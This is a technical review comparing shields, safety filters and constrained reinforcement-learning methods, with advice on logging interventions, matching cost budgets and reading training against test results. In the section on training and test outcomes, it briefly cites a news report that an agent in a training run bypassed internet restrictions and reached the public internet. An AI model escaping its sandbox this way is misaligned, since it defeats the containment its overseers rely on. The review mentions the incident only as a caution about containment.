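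For most high-dimensional tasks, nobody can compute such an oracle. The closest substitute is a shield that runs copies of the test simulator, if it has a good backup controller.

### What to log

The log should contain both the proposed and the executed action at every step. From these the evaluator can calculate the intervention rate,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\tilde a_t\neq a_t],$$

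where $T$ is the number of steps. With continuous actions it also helps to log the size of each correction, because a projection from 0.21 to 0.20 and one from 1.0 to 0.2 both count as one intervention.

A high intervention rate can mean that the policy often chooses unsafe actions or that the shield blocks safe ones. In a simulator, the evaluator can check by returning to the moment of an intervention, playing the blocked action, and then letting the backup controller take over. If the agent stays safe, the intervention was unnecessary. A high rate also makes the return a poor measure of the learned policy. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the agent in effect behaved like a standard hand-designed controller.

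Masking needs a different measure, because the agent never proposes a blocked action. Krasowski and colleagues divide the average size of the safe action range during an episode by its size when the system is balanced. As written, this ratio rises when the agent has more freedom, so it isn't comparable to the other methods' intervention rates. The probability that the unmasked policy gives to blocked actions would be a better match, since it equals the intervention rate the same policy would have under replacement.

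An evaluation should record why each violation happened despite the shield. The model may have been wrong, the episode may have started in a state that no action could make safe, or the agent may have bypassed the shield. Brorholt and colleagues' agent bypasses the shield to take a random action on 5% of training steps. If no action meets their shield's safety threshold, a fallback rule permits actions within one percentage point of the safest. In most of their environments, the adaptive shield relied mainly on this rule for the first 1,000 episodes, before it had any data. Logging each use of the rule shows how often no action met the threshold.

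Experiments should log run time because a shield that responds too late can't protect a real robot. The shield that Gadipudi and colleagues used checks every pair of robots, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of robots. It took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, a third of the 50 milliseconds available. The policy without a shield took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at any team size.

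Finally, the evaluator should record the data and violations from building the shield. Oh and colleagues report violations during the training of the task policy, but they had already trained the shield's networks by trial and error in a simulator. A constrained learner's total includes the violations it made while learning what is dangerous, so the two totals don't cover the same stages of training. If the shield was trained in a simulator and the task policy will be trained on a real robot, it is reasonable to leave the simulated violations out of the total. The designer can also reuse a shield for other tasks with the same robot and safety rule, which spreads the data and violations over those tasks. The evaluator should still report the violations from both stages.

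### Scoring both sides under the same constraint

A learner with a cost budget of 25 satisfies its constraint if its cost is 24, while most shields are designed to keep the cost at zero. Oh and colleagues describe their own safety requirement as a CMDP with a budget of exactly zero, yet they counted violations to compare their shield with the standard version of CPO, which allows costs up to a budget. CPO's higher count shows that it is unsuitable if no violation is acceptable, but not that it exceeded its budget.

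Suppose a constrained learner has a return of 30 and a mean cost of 24, and a shielded agent has a return of 26 and no cost. With a budget of 25, both pass and the learner is better. If no violation is acceptable, only the shielded agent passes. An evaluator can report both verdicts, but it is more informative to retrain the learner with budgets of 10, 5 and 1 and see how its return falls. If it still earns 28 at a mean cost of 1, the shield's last unit of safety costs two units of return. (The series stops at 1 because Lagrangian learners cope badly with a budget of zero.)

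The shield can also be changed to enforce a constraint closer to the learner's. One way is to track how much of the budget is left in the episode and block an action only if the robot might then be unable to leave the hazard before the budget runs out. The robot can then incur a cost of up to 25 in every episode. This is still stricter than limiting the average to 25, because no single episode may exceed 25. The closest comparison is therefore with a learner that also tracks its remaining budget, such as PPO-Sauté.

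If a probabilistic shield allows a violation in at most 5% of episodes, a cost budget of 0.05 gives the learner the same limit, provided that the first violation in an episode costs 1 and later ones cost 0.

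## What comparisons between shields and constrained learners have found

Researchers have compared constrained learners with a range of shields, from shields given the exact probability of every dangerous transition to shields that, like the learners, have only the experience they collect. Exact probabilities are mostly available in small environments, so the cleanest results come from comparisons that are least informative about large ones.

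### Exact models of small worlds

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield for environments with a finite set of states and known probabilities of moving between them. Their constraint limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, for example to 1%. The shield first computes the lowest probability any policy can achieve from each state. It also tracks a safety level, the risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent assigns a new level to every state it might land in. The average of the new levels, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the current level, and no level can be lower than the lowest risk achievable from its state.

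Suppose the level is 0.1 and the next action leads to a left or a right corridor with equal probability. The right corridor has a shortcut that increases reward but carries a 20% risk, and the left one has nothing of interest. The agent can assign 0.2 to the right corridor and 0 to the left, which averages 0.1, and then take the shortcut whenever it ends up there. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.1 in every state would forbid the shortcut. The levels also track the risk already taken, so the agent can't take the same 10% risk repeatedly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules keeps its total risk within the limit, both during and after training.

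They trained PPO behind the shield and compared it with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, using ten runs of each:

| Environment | States | Longest episode | Risk allowed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, small | 81 | 100 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, large | 900 | 250 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 600 | 1% | 200,000 |
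| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

(The count for Pac-Man leaves out the coins, which affect the reward but not safety.)

Shielded PPO stayed within the allowed risk throughout training in every environment, and in the bomb and bridge tasks it earned close to the maximum reward of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also learned to satisfy the constraint, but they earned clearly less reward on every task. Shielded PPO learned a little more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly on the bridge tasks, where the shortest route is too risky and the agent has to find a detour.

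The constrained learners had to discover the dangers by experience in a short training run. They updated their policies every 2,048 steps, so a run of 25,000 steps contained only twelve updates. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 10, so one unit of cost initially counted as much as ten units of reward, and the learner had few chances to lower it. Shielded PPO had equally short training, so its advantage in learning speed is real, but it is little evidence about the policies that the other learners would eventually reach.

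A second comparison partly addresses this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the allowed risk to 50%, gave the baselines larger batches and used three runs. CPO found the best policy on the media task and the small bomb grid, with roughly the allowed risk, but more slowly than shielded PPO. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task. On the large bomb grid and both bridges, neither baseline converged within a million steps, which is only 50 updates with batches of 20,000 steps.

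*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that makes shields easier to build. The software generates the shield's model automatically from a grid world's code, so the model always matches the environment. Pranger and Könighofer compared PPO with and without a shield in two grid worlds, with five runs each, but did not include a constrained learner.

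In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high reward early on and fell only a few times. Some falls are expected because the threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk in an episode can be higher.

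In the other world, an opponent patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent. The shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst move for the agent, and it allowed no risk. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and keep away from the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it. Only a fixed penalty of 1 discouraged the unshielded agent from getting caught, so this result shows that a shield can work better than a fixed penalty. A constrained learner would have raised the penalty when the agent kept getting caught.

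### A filter that runs the simulator

Oh and colleagues moved to larger observations and also proved what a shield, which they call a safety filter, can cost in return. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep it there from state $s$. An ideal filter $\phi$ replaces every other action with one from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves the safe actions alone. Suppose a policy trained behind this filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return available there. The theorem says that the policy and filter together then satisfy

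$$V(s)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } s\in\Omega^*,$$

where $V(s)$ is their expected discounted return from $s$, and $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the best that any policy can achieve without ever violating the constraint.

The proof rests on a simple observation. The agent can propose anything, but the actions it can actually execute are exactly the safe ones. If $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the best discounted return afterwards, then

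$$\max_{a}\,Q(s,\phi(s,a))=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a).$$

If a robot can safely accelerate at any rate from −1 to 0.2, the filter turns proposed accelerations between −1 and 1 into accelerations between −1 and 0.2. The best acceleration available with the filter is therefore the same as the best one available to a robot limited to safe accelerations.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that the environment doesn't change over time, that rewards are bounded and that an ideal filter exists. It also requires a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind. It covers only the eventual return, so learning may still be slow, for instance because the filter gives different unsafe proposals the same result. The comparison is with the best policy that *never* violates the constraint, which may earn much less than one that takes some risk. In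 the gravity-well task of Brorholt and colleagues, even an oracle shield that tolerated a little risk reduced reward by a third.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. The rollout filter checks that a learned fallback policy could still stop the car within 100 simulated steps, and it may block safe actions when the fallback isn't skilful enough. The value filter relies on a neural network's estimate and can also let unsafe actions through. In the Goal task, the car observes 72 numbers and drives to a fixed target without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it observes 40 numbers and earns reward for circling quickly inside a square wall.

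SAC with the rollout filter had no violations during training on either task in any of five runs. SAC with the value filter had some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle. On Goal, both filtered agents reached nearly the same return in tests, and CPO was far behind after the same amount of training. On Circle, the rollout filter gave a clearly higher return than the value filter or plain SAC, while CPO had hardly learned anything.

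The comparison with CPO is unequal in several ways. Training lasted 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, whereas Eckel and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on the same benchmark. When Oh and colleagues let CPO run until it converged, its return on Goal caught up with that of the filtered agents. On Circle, it matched plain SAC and the value filter but stayed below the rollout filter. They ran CPO as released, but tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the best. They describe the networks as equally large in the main text, but list 64 neurons per layer for CPO and 256 for SAC in the appendix. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent on Goal.

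The higher return on Circle is more convincing evidence for the rollout filter, because the filter also achieved a higher return than plain SAC, which used the same learning algorithm. The task rewards speed close to a wall, and hitting the wall ends the episode. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by preventing those crashes, which gave the agent more useful experience. On Goal, the car can often reach the target without going near an obstacle, so the filter had less to prevent.

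### A backup controller and learned dynamics

Many systems have neither an exact model nor a simulator that the shield can run, so the shield has to learn how the system behaves. Latent shielding and the approximate shielding that Goodall and Belardinelli tested on Atari games both do this with a neural world model, usually without strict guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with every prediction.

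The shield relies on a simple backup controller and a safe region, where that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for a set number of steps. For each step, it predicts a region of likely states, whose shape can change from one step to the next. The shield permits the action if the predicted region never includes an unsafe state and ends inside the safe region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

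The guarantee for an episode comes from adding up the risk at each step. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the total over 200 steps is at most 2%, so at least 98% of such episodes should be safe. (The caption of the results table gives a risk ten times smaller, but the listed guarantees fit 1 in 10,000.) Verifying a risk this small by sampling, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 simulated futures per check. Calculating the region directly with the Gaussian process is faster, but on a pole-balancing task a check 20 steps ahead still takes 1.7 seconds, which would be far too slow for a real pole.

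The guarantee also assumes that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this and describe the deviations as mostly negligible. On the tasks with obstacles, however, the predictions failed the test at more than half of the steps. With 5,000 samples per step, the test detects even slight deviations, so the failures don't show that the guarantee is badly wrong.

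Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on ten tasks, with five runs each. The shielded agent completed every episode safely at the end of training. The table gives returns, with the share of safe episodes in brackets for the two constrained learners:

| Task | State size | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 4 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
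| Pole balancing, second reward | 4 | 31 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 2 | 91 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Obstacle, easy | 4 | 32 | 33 (100%) | 33 (100%) |
| Obstacle, harder | 4 | 23 | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Speed limit on a line | 2 | 23 | 23 (97%) | 23 (0%) |
| Speed limit on a plane | 4 | 24 | 24 (97%) | 24 (7%) |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The table omits two more obstacle tasks because their results look unreliable. The paper lists identical returns on the two tasks for CPO, and does the same for PPO-Lagrangian, although the tasks have different goals and obstacles.

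The table shows results from the end of training. The shielded agent violated constraints early on, before the Gaussian processes had enough data. The policy it learned remained unsafe without the shield, even at the end of training.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because their shield has a backup controller and a safe region, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian lack. They therefore also compare it with two older shields, model predictive shielding (MPS) and its dynamic version (DMPS). This comparison favors the older shields, which are given an exact model of how the system moves and were tested on versions of the tasks without noise or disturbances. The new shield had the highest return of the three, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks, but some of its leads are well within the spread between runs. On the harder obstacle task, it earned 23 on average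 and DMPS earned 20, with standard errors of 6 and 14.

PPO-Lagrangian's results on the line with a speed limit suggest a problem with the baseline. It broke the speed limit in every episode even though its cost limit was 0.01, and it earned no more reward than the shielded agent, which never broke the speed limit. Driving slowly loses almost no reward on this task, so a Lagrangian learner that works properly should have learned to do it. In the much larger tests by Ray and colleagues and by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian was one of the most reliable learners at staying within its cost limit. Its failures here are probably due more to the settings or the length of training than to Lagrangian methods in general.

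CPO's result on the second pole-balancing task is a stronger argument against using the shield. CPO was safe in 98% of episodes, the same share that the shield's theory guarantees, and earned five times the shielded agent's return. CPO would be the better choice if the designer required 98% of episodes to be safe, although it comes with no guarantee and its measured rate is uncertain by about a percentage point. Only the shields would meet a requirement that every episode be safe. DMPS earned a return of 65 on this task with perfect knowledge of the system, so strict safety substantially reduces return here even without model errors.

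The hopper has the largest state in these experiments, and the shield intervened on every step, so the learned policy played no part in the robot's perfect safety record. The robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward, so a return of exactly 1,000 in 1,000 steps means it stayed upright and made no progress. The backup controller's safe region was so small that the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable. Goodall and Belardinelli report this result and conclude that the shield's usefulness depends heavily on the backup controller. The Gaussian processes also need a lot of computation above about 20 dimensions.

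### A shield with no model at all

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes these advantages. Its shield, ProSh, starts with no model, simulator or backup controller. It learns a backup policy that tries to minimise cost and a critic that estimates the cost each action leads to. It also limits average cost, as an ordinary constrained learner does, which makes this the most even comparison of the group.

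ProSh mixes the agent's action with the backup action. If the remaining budget is 5, the agent's choice is likely to lead to a cost of 8 and the backup's to a cost of 2, the shield uses the backup with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{8-5}{8-2}=0.5,$$

which gives an average cost of 5. (This leaves out discounting.) Individual episodes can exceed the budget. A shield that forbade this would rule out some policies that satisfy the average, such as one that takes a costly but profitable action half of the time.

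The theoretical guarantee depends on the critic. If its error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the initial budget and $\gamma_c$ is the discount for costs. At a discount of 0.99, the second term is $200\Delta$, so an error of 0.05 is enough to double a budget of 10. Nobody knows the largest error of a neural network over all states, so in practice the guarantee can't replace measurement.

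Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three runs each. ProSh builds on TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, so the closest baselines were TD3 with an ordinary multiplier and TD3 with a PID-controlled one. They also included CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté, and ran every baseline with the OmniSafe library's settings for each task.

| Task | Budget | ProSh's cost | Rivals within budget | ProSh's return |
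|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah speed limit | 10 | Within budget throughout | PPO-Sauté, TD3 with PID | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper speed limit | 10 | Within budget throughout | PPO-Sauté | Below PPO-Sauté, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Circle, Point robot | 10 | Within budget after a brief start | PPO-Sauté | Above PPO-Sauté, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Circle, Car robot | 10 | Within budget after a brief start | PPO-Sauté | Above PPO-Sauté, just below CPO and FOCOPS |
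| Goal, Point robot | 5 | Within budget on average | PPO-Sauté | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Goal, Car robot | 5 | Within budget on average | PPO-Sauté | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

ProSh did better than the two TD3 learners on every task except the half-cheetah, where the PID version performed about as well. Both TD3 learners went far over budget on the Goal tasks, and on the Point robot's Circle task they were unsafe without getting more reward. All three learners share the same base algorithm, so the shield probably explains the difference.

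CPO and FOCOPS are harder to judge. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count them as unsafe on the hopper after adding the spread between runs to the mean cost. By that standard, ProSh also fails on both Goal tasks. The standard also tends to fail learners whose cost settles at the budget, because any spread between runs pushes the total over it. ProSh's return on the Goal tasks may be lower only because it keeps its cost lower. Retraining CPO and FOCOPS with smaller budgets would test this.

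Even without a shield, PPO-Sauté was at least as safe as ProSh on every task. It also had the highest return of any method on the hopper, but its return on the Goal tasks was close to zero. It was far less reliable on CRAX, where it stayed within budget on only a quarter of the tasks, so these results may not hold for other settings of its discount.

### Which findings hold across the studies

Wherever researchers compared the same algorithm with and without a shield, the shield reduced violations during training. This held in grids with a few hundred states and for a car with 72 numbers in each observation, and whether the shield's knowledge was supplied in advance or learned. It is therefore the finding least likely to depend on a particular set-up.

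Not every shield was safe from the first step. Oh and colleagues achieved zero violations with a filter that ran the same simulator in which they tested the car. The shield with known probabilities kept to its risk limit from the start because its model was exact. The Gaussian-process shield had violations until it had collected enough data, and ProSh was briefly over budget on two tasks. Early violations are to be expected when a shield has to learn, so a designer whose robot must avoid them needs a model from another source.

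Shields have varying effects on return. They raised it where crashes would otherwise have cut learning short, as on the Circle task, but lowered it where the safe region was small or the backup controller was weak, as on the hopper. Several of the largest advantages over constrained learners come from short training runs, and CPO closed at least part of the gap when trained for longer. The results therefore support the claim that a well-informed shield speeds up safe learning, but they don't show that shielded agents generally end up with a higher return than constrained learners.

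The four comparisons with constrained learners are not fully independent. Three have overlapping authors at Imperial College London and used the same software library for their baselines. Two of these three started PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 10, and PPO-Lagrangian did unusually badly in both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* chose its Lagrangian baseline more carefully, taking the settings with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. This excludes settings that avoid violations by doing nothing, and it gives the constrained learner a fair chance to be safe.

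## Reading training and test results together

An evaluator who has logged training and then tested the frozen policy can judge whether training was safe and whether the finished policy is safe, which gives four possible outcomes for each run. The value of each outcome depends on where the agent trained, because an unsafe step might harm someone on a factory floor but not in a simulator.

### What the four outcomes license

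Here, "safe in training" means that every policy the agent used while learning stayed within the cost budget. A low cost rate is weaker evidence of this, because low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

| In training | At test | If training was in a simulator | If training was on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The policy is fit for the tested conditions | The same, and learning stayed within the accepted level of harm |
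| Unsafe | Safe | The policy is fit for the tested conditions | The policy is usable, but the harm is done and retraining may repeat it |
| Safe | Unsafe | The policy is unfit on its own | The policy is unfit on its own, though learning it was acceptable |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The policy is unfit | The policy is unfit, and so is this way of training it |

In a simulator, the training results barely affect whether to use the policy. They still matter to anyone who wants to run the same algorithm on a real robot later, because they give a rough idea of what would happen there. Simulated violations are harmless only while the agent can't reach anything outside the simulator. The news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it reached the public internet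 on 20 September 2026, and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

A safe test in a simulator also supports claims about reality only as far as the simulator is accurate. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for agents that plan inside a learned model. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, and proves that if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, a policy whose penalized cost is within budget is also within budget in reality. For example, if the model predicts a cost of 20 and its error could add 8, the real cost could be 28, so the test hasn't shown that the policy meets a budget of 25.

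For small problems with a finite number of states, the same argument guarantees with high probability that every policy used in training is safe. But the guarantee needs a lot of data. In a world with 100 states and four actions, over 1,000 episodes and at 95% confidence, Ma and colleagues' formula gives no useful information about an action until the agent has tried it about 216 times in that state. They acknowledge that the exact penalty may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. Their practical version raises the penalty when the real cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when it doesn't, so the agent becomes more careful only after a violation.

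On hardware, "unsafe in training, safe at test" is an awkward result because the finished policy is usable, but anyone deciding whether to train another one, for a new robot or a changed floor plan, has to expect the same damage again.

A policy can be safe in training but unsafe at test for several ordinary reasons. The evaluator may have switched off a shield that was on during training, or used harder layouts. The final policy may also be worse than the average one. If a Lagrangian learner's cost swings between 15 and 30, its training average is about 22, but a run that stops at the top of a swing ends with a policy whose cost is 30. A log of separate stages would show these swings, but the cost rate would not. The remedy depends on the cause, so the evaluator should find the cause before blaming the algorithm.

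Offline learners cause no violations while they learn, so only two of the four outcomes are possible for them, and these differ only in the test result. If an exploring agent collected the data, however, its violations count as part of the harm from producing the policy, whereas training on recordings of people doing their ordinary work adds no harm.

A system that keeps learning after release has no finished policy to test. Each version is in use while training continues, so every version has to stay within budget. A test result applies only to the version tested. A test of 300 episodes with no violations puts the violation rate below 1%, but a system that updates daily would need 300 new episodes every day to support the same claim for each new version. If the tests are clean but the log since release contains violations, the log should count for more, because it records what happened in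 actual use. If the log is clean but a test fails, the system may not have encountered the hard cases in use yet, and going back to the last version that passed is the cautious choice.

### Violations in tuning runs

Published training costs almost always come from the final runs, after researchers have chosen the algorithm's settings. Ray and colleagues tuned their settings by hand. Tomilin and colleagues ran broad sweeps over settings and calculated their violation metric from the main training runs alone. Agents also broke constraints in the discarded runs, but researchers usually don't add up those violations.

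Unsafe steps during tuning don't matter in a simulator, but on a real robot they can easily cause more harm than those in the final run. Suppose method A needs one run with 10,000 unsafe steps, while method B has only 1,000 unsafe steps per run but needs 20 runs before its settings work. If only the final run is published, B's figure would be a tenth of A's, although B took twice as many unsafe steps in total. Extra seeds also add unsafe steps, since each is another complete training run.

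A method that works with its default settings has a safety advantage on hardware. An evaluator can measure this advantage by reporting the violations from all runs on the robot, including failed ones, alongside the usual figure for a single run.

### The Safety Gym results

The 2019 results by Ray and colleagues show how much two safety figures for the same learner can differ. All values are given as fractions of the corresponding value for plain PPO, averaged over 18 tasks with three seeds each. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

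| Learner | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

PPO-Lagrangian ends with 2.6% of PPO's excess cost but has 24.5% of its cost rate. The excess includes only cost above the budget of 25, while the cost rate includes all cost. The gap between the two percentages is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted unsafely at first and learned to be safe later, though that may be partly true.

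Suppose PPO incurs a cost of 100 in every training episode, and a constrained learner incurs a cost of 25. The constrained learner never exceeds its budget, so its excess is zero, but its cost rate is still 25% of PPO's.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the real rows. A learner with a constant cost of 27 would have an excess of 2/75, or 2.7%, and a cost rate of 27%. One with a constant cost of 69 would have an excess of 59% and a cost rate of 69%, close to CPO's figures. Neither learner gets safer during training, so most of the gap could come from how the two measures are defined. This doesn't rule out an early overshoot, because PPO's real cost differs between tasks and an average of ratios can hide a lot of detail.

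The results by difficulty suggest the same thing. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 29.9% of PPO's on the nine easier tasks and 19.0% on the nine harder ones. The harder tasks have more hazards, which raises PPO's cost, so the fixed budget of 25 is a smaller share of that cost. A direct check would compare the raw cost rate with the threshold of 0.025, which Ray and colleagues mark on their plots for each task.

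The final costs in the middle column come from the end of the training curves, not from a separate test of a frozen policy. Both safety columns therefore describe training episodes, and they differ partly because one covers only late training and the other covers all of it.

### Does the ranking rule hold up?

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of reward. This is sensible. CPO, for example, earned three times PPO-Lagrangian's return, and a rule that let a gain like that compensate for violations would need an exchange rate between return and violations. Choosing that rate is the same problem as choosing a penalty, which the constraint was supposed to avoid.

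Taken literally, though, the rule fails almost every algorithm, including PPO-Lagrangian, whose average excess is 2.6%. Ray and colleagues allow for this by accepting averages "within noise of zero". Some allowance is unavoidable because runs below the limit don't offset runs above it. A learner whose final cost is 23 on one run and 27 on the next has a positive average excess, even though its mean cost is exactly at the limit of 25. Evaluators have to decide how much noise to accept, preferably before seeing the results, and three seeds are few for estimating that noise.

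The rule can also rank a useless agent first. On the six tasks for Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an excess of 2.1% and a return of 0.0% of PPO's. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return with slightly more excess cost than PPO. If PPO-Lagrangian's excess counts as noise, the rule ranks it above CPO, which places a robot that accomplishes nothing above one that ignores the hazards. That ranking is correct as a judgement about safety, but nobody could use either robot. A minimum return, fixed in advance, would disqualify both.

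The rule often can't rank two agents that both satisfy the constraint, because it places one above the other only if it is no worse on either return or cost rate. Over all 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so the rule ranks neither above the other. On the six Point tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks higher because it has both the better return (56.5% against 34.8%) and the better cost rate (27.4% against 27.8%). The cost rates there differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so a slightly higher cost rate for TRPO-Lagrangian would have left the two agents unranked.

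The most serious problem is that the rule uses cost rate, which reflects cost during training, only when both agents pass the final check. If one agent costs 20 per episode for nearly all of training and ends at 26, while another costs 200 for most of training and ends at 24, the rule ranks the second higher because only that agent passes. This is defensible in a simulator. But if the training happened on a real robot, the second agent did about ten times the damage for a final cost only two units lower.

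When training takes place in the real world, an evaluator can fix this by treating training cost as a constraint with its own limit and applying the rule to both constraints. The agent with a cost of 200 then fails as well, and the evaluator has to compare the two failing agents by how far each exceeds the limits.

### Fast learning and safe learning

In the CRAX results of Tomilin and colleagues, P3O learned fastest on average, and faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also overshot the budget most. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four constrained learners ended within budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training.

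Agents that learn quickly appear to violate constraints more, but this seems to depend on how well the algorithm suits the task. FOCOPS is a counterexample on the goal, pushing and reaching tasks, where it learned the fastest of the four algorithms and P3O had the most violation. FOCOPS barely learned at all on the humanoid speed limit, the spider that has to lift its feet, and the walker's hazard path.

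P3O's overshoot during training is no reason to avoid it for a user who trains in simulation and needs a humanoid that keeps to a speed limit. For a user with a physical humanoid, the same result is a warning that P3O tends to exceed its budget during training, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect. Nobody would train a real robot the way this task does. Each control step lasts 0.015 seconds, so the 500 million training steps would take about 87 days of continuous walking, with an average overshoot larger than the whole budget.

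Methods with similar final scores can also have different training histories. PPO-Lagrangian and its PID variant had similar final scores on the easiest level, but the PID variant learned faster on the circling and speed-limit tasks, while plain PPO-Lagrangian learned faster on pushing, foot-lifting and the hazard path.

### Controlling cost while collecting data

On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from actions chosen by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse stored experience, and they can collect it with a policy that explores more than the target policy they are training. The target policy can therefore satisfy the constraint while the policy that controls the robot during training violates it.

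Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, apply one budget to both training and test costs. They write that on-policy methods satisfy this double requirement naturally. That claim is too strong, since the on-policy learners in CRAX exceeded their budgets during training on most tasks. On-policy learning links the two costs at any given moment, but it doesn't make the early policies safe.

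Their algorithm, COX-Q, controls each exploratory action in two stages:

1. It picks a direction in which to change the target policy's action. If the estimated cost is within budget, it heads for higher reward. If not, it looks for a direction that doesn't lower the optimistic reward estimate or raise the optimistic cost estimate.
2. It limits the size of the change. With a budget of 10 and an estimated cost of 7, a full-sized change that would add 6 shrinks to half, which brings the estimate to exactly 10. If the estimate is already over budget and the change would raise it further, COX-Q doesn't explore on that step.

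COX-Q also reduces the maximum size of the change when recent costs have been above budget. Li and colleagues report that COX-Q controlled cost during data collection and was competitive on safety at test, on speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks. They contrast it with ORAC, an earlier off-policy learner that did well in tests but has no limit on the cost of collecting data, a difference that ORAC's test results alone would not show.

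All of this relies on the cost estimates, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are unreliable early in training, when the agent has little data. COX-Q learns from scratch, so it can't avoid the first mistakes. A method that becomes reliable only after the first thousand episodes is little help to a designer who expects most of the danger during them.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid the unprotected start by requiring a cautious policy before learning begins. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it may perform poorly as long as it is safe. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of cost in each episode. Before each action it adds a pessimistic estimate of what the episode would still cost if the agent took that action and the cautious policy then took over. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, an estimate of 12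 lets the action through. An estimate of 16 would bring the total to 26, so the cautious policy acts instead. (This leaves out discounting.)

The agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that is better than the cautious policy without triggering it.

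Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They also report an unusually strict training metric, the largest cost recorded at any time during learning, which reveals periods of high cost that an average could hide. Each recorded cost is an estimate from a batch of episodes, so the maximum tends to rise with the number of estimates even if the policy never changes. Runs with different numbers of measurements therefore aren't quite comparable.

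The SOOPER experiments used five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout learning on all five. Some baselines also did so on some tasks, and SOOPER performed at least as well as any of those. All methods started from the same cautious policy, which makes the comparison fairer than many comparisons between shields and constrained learners.

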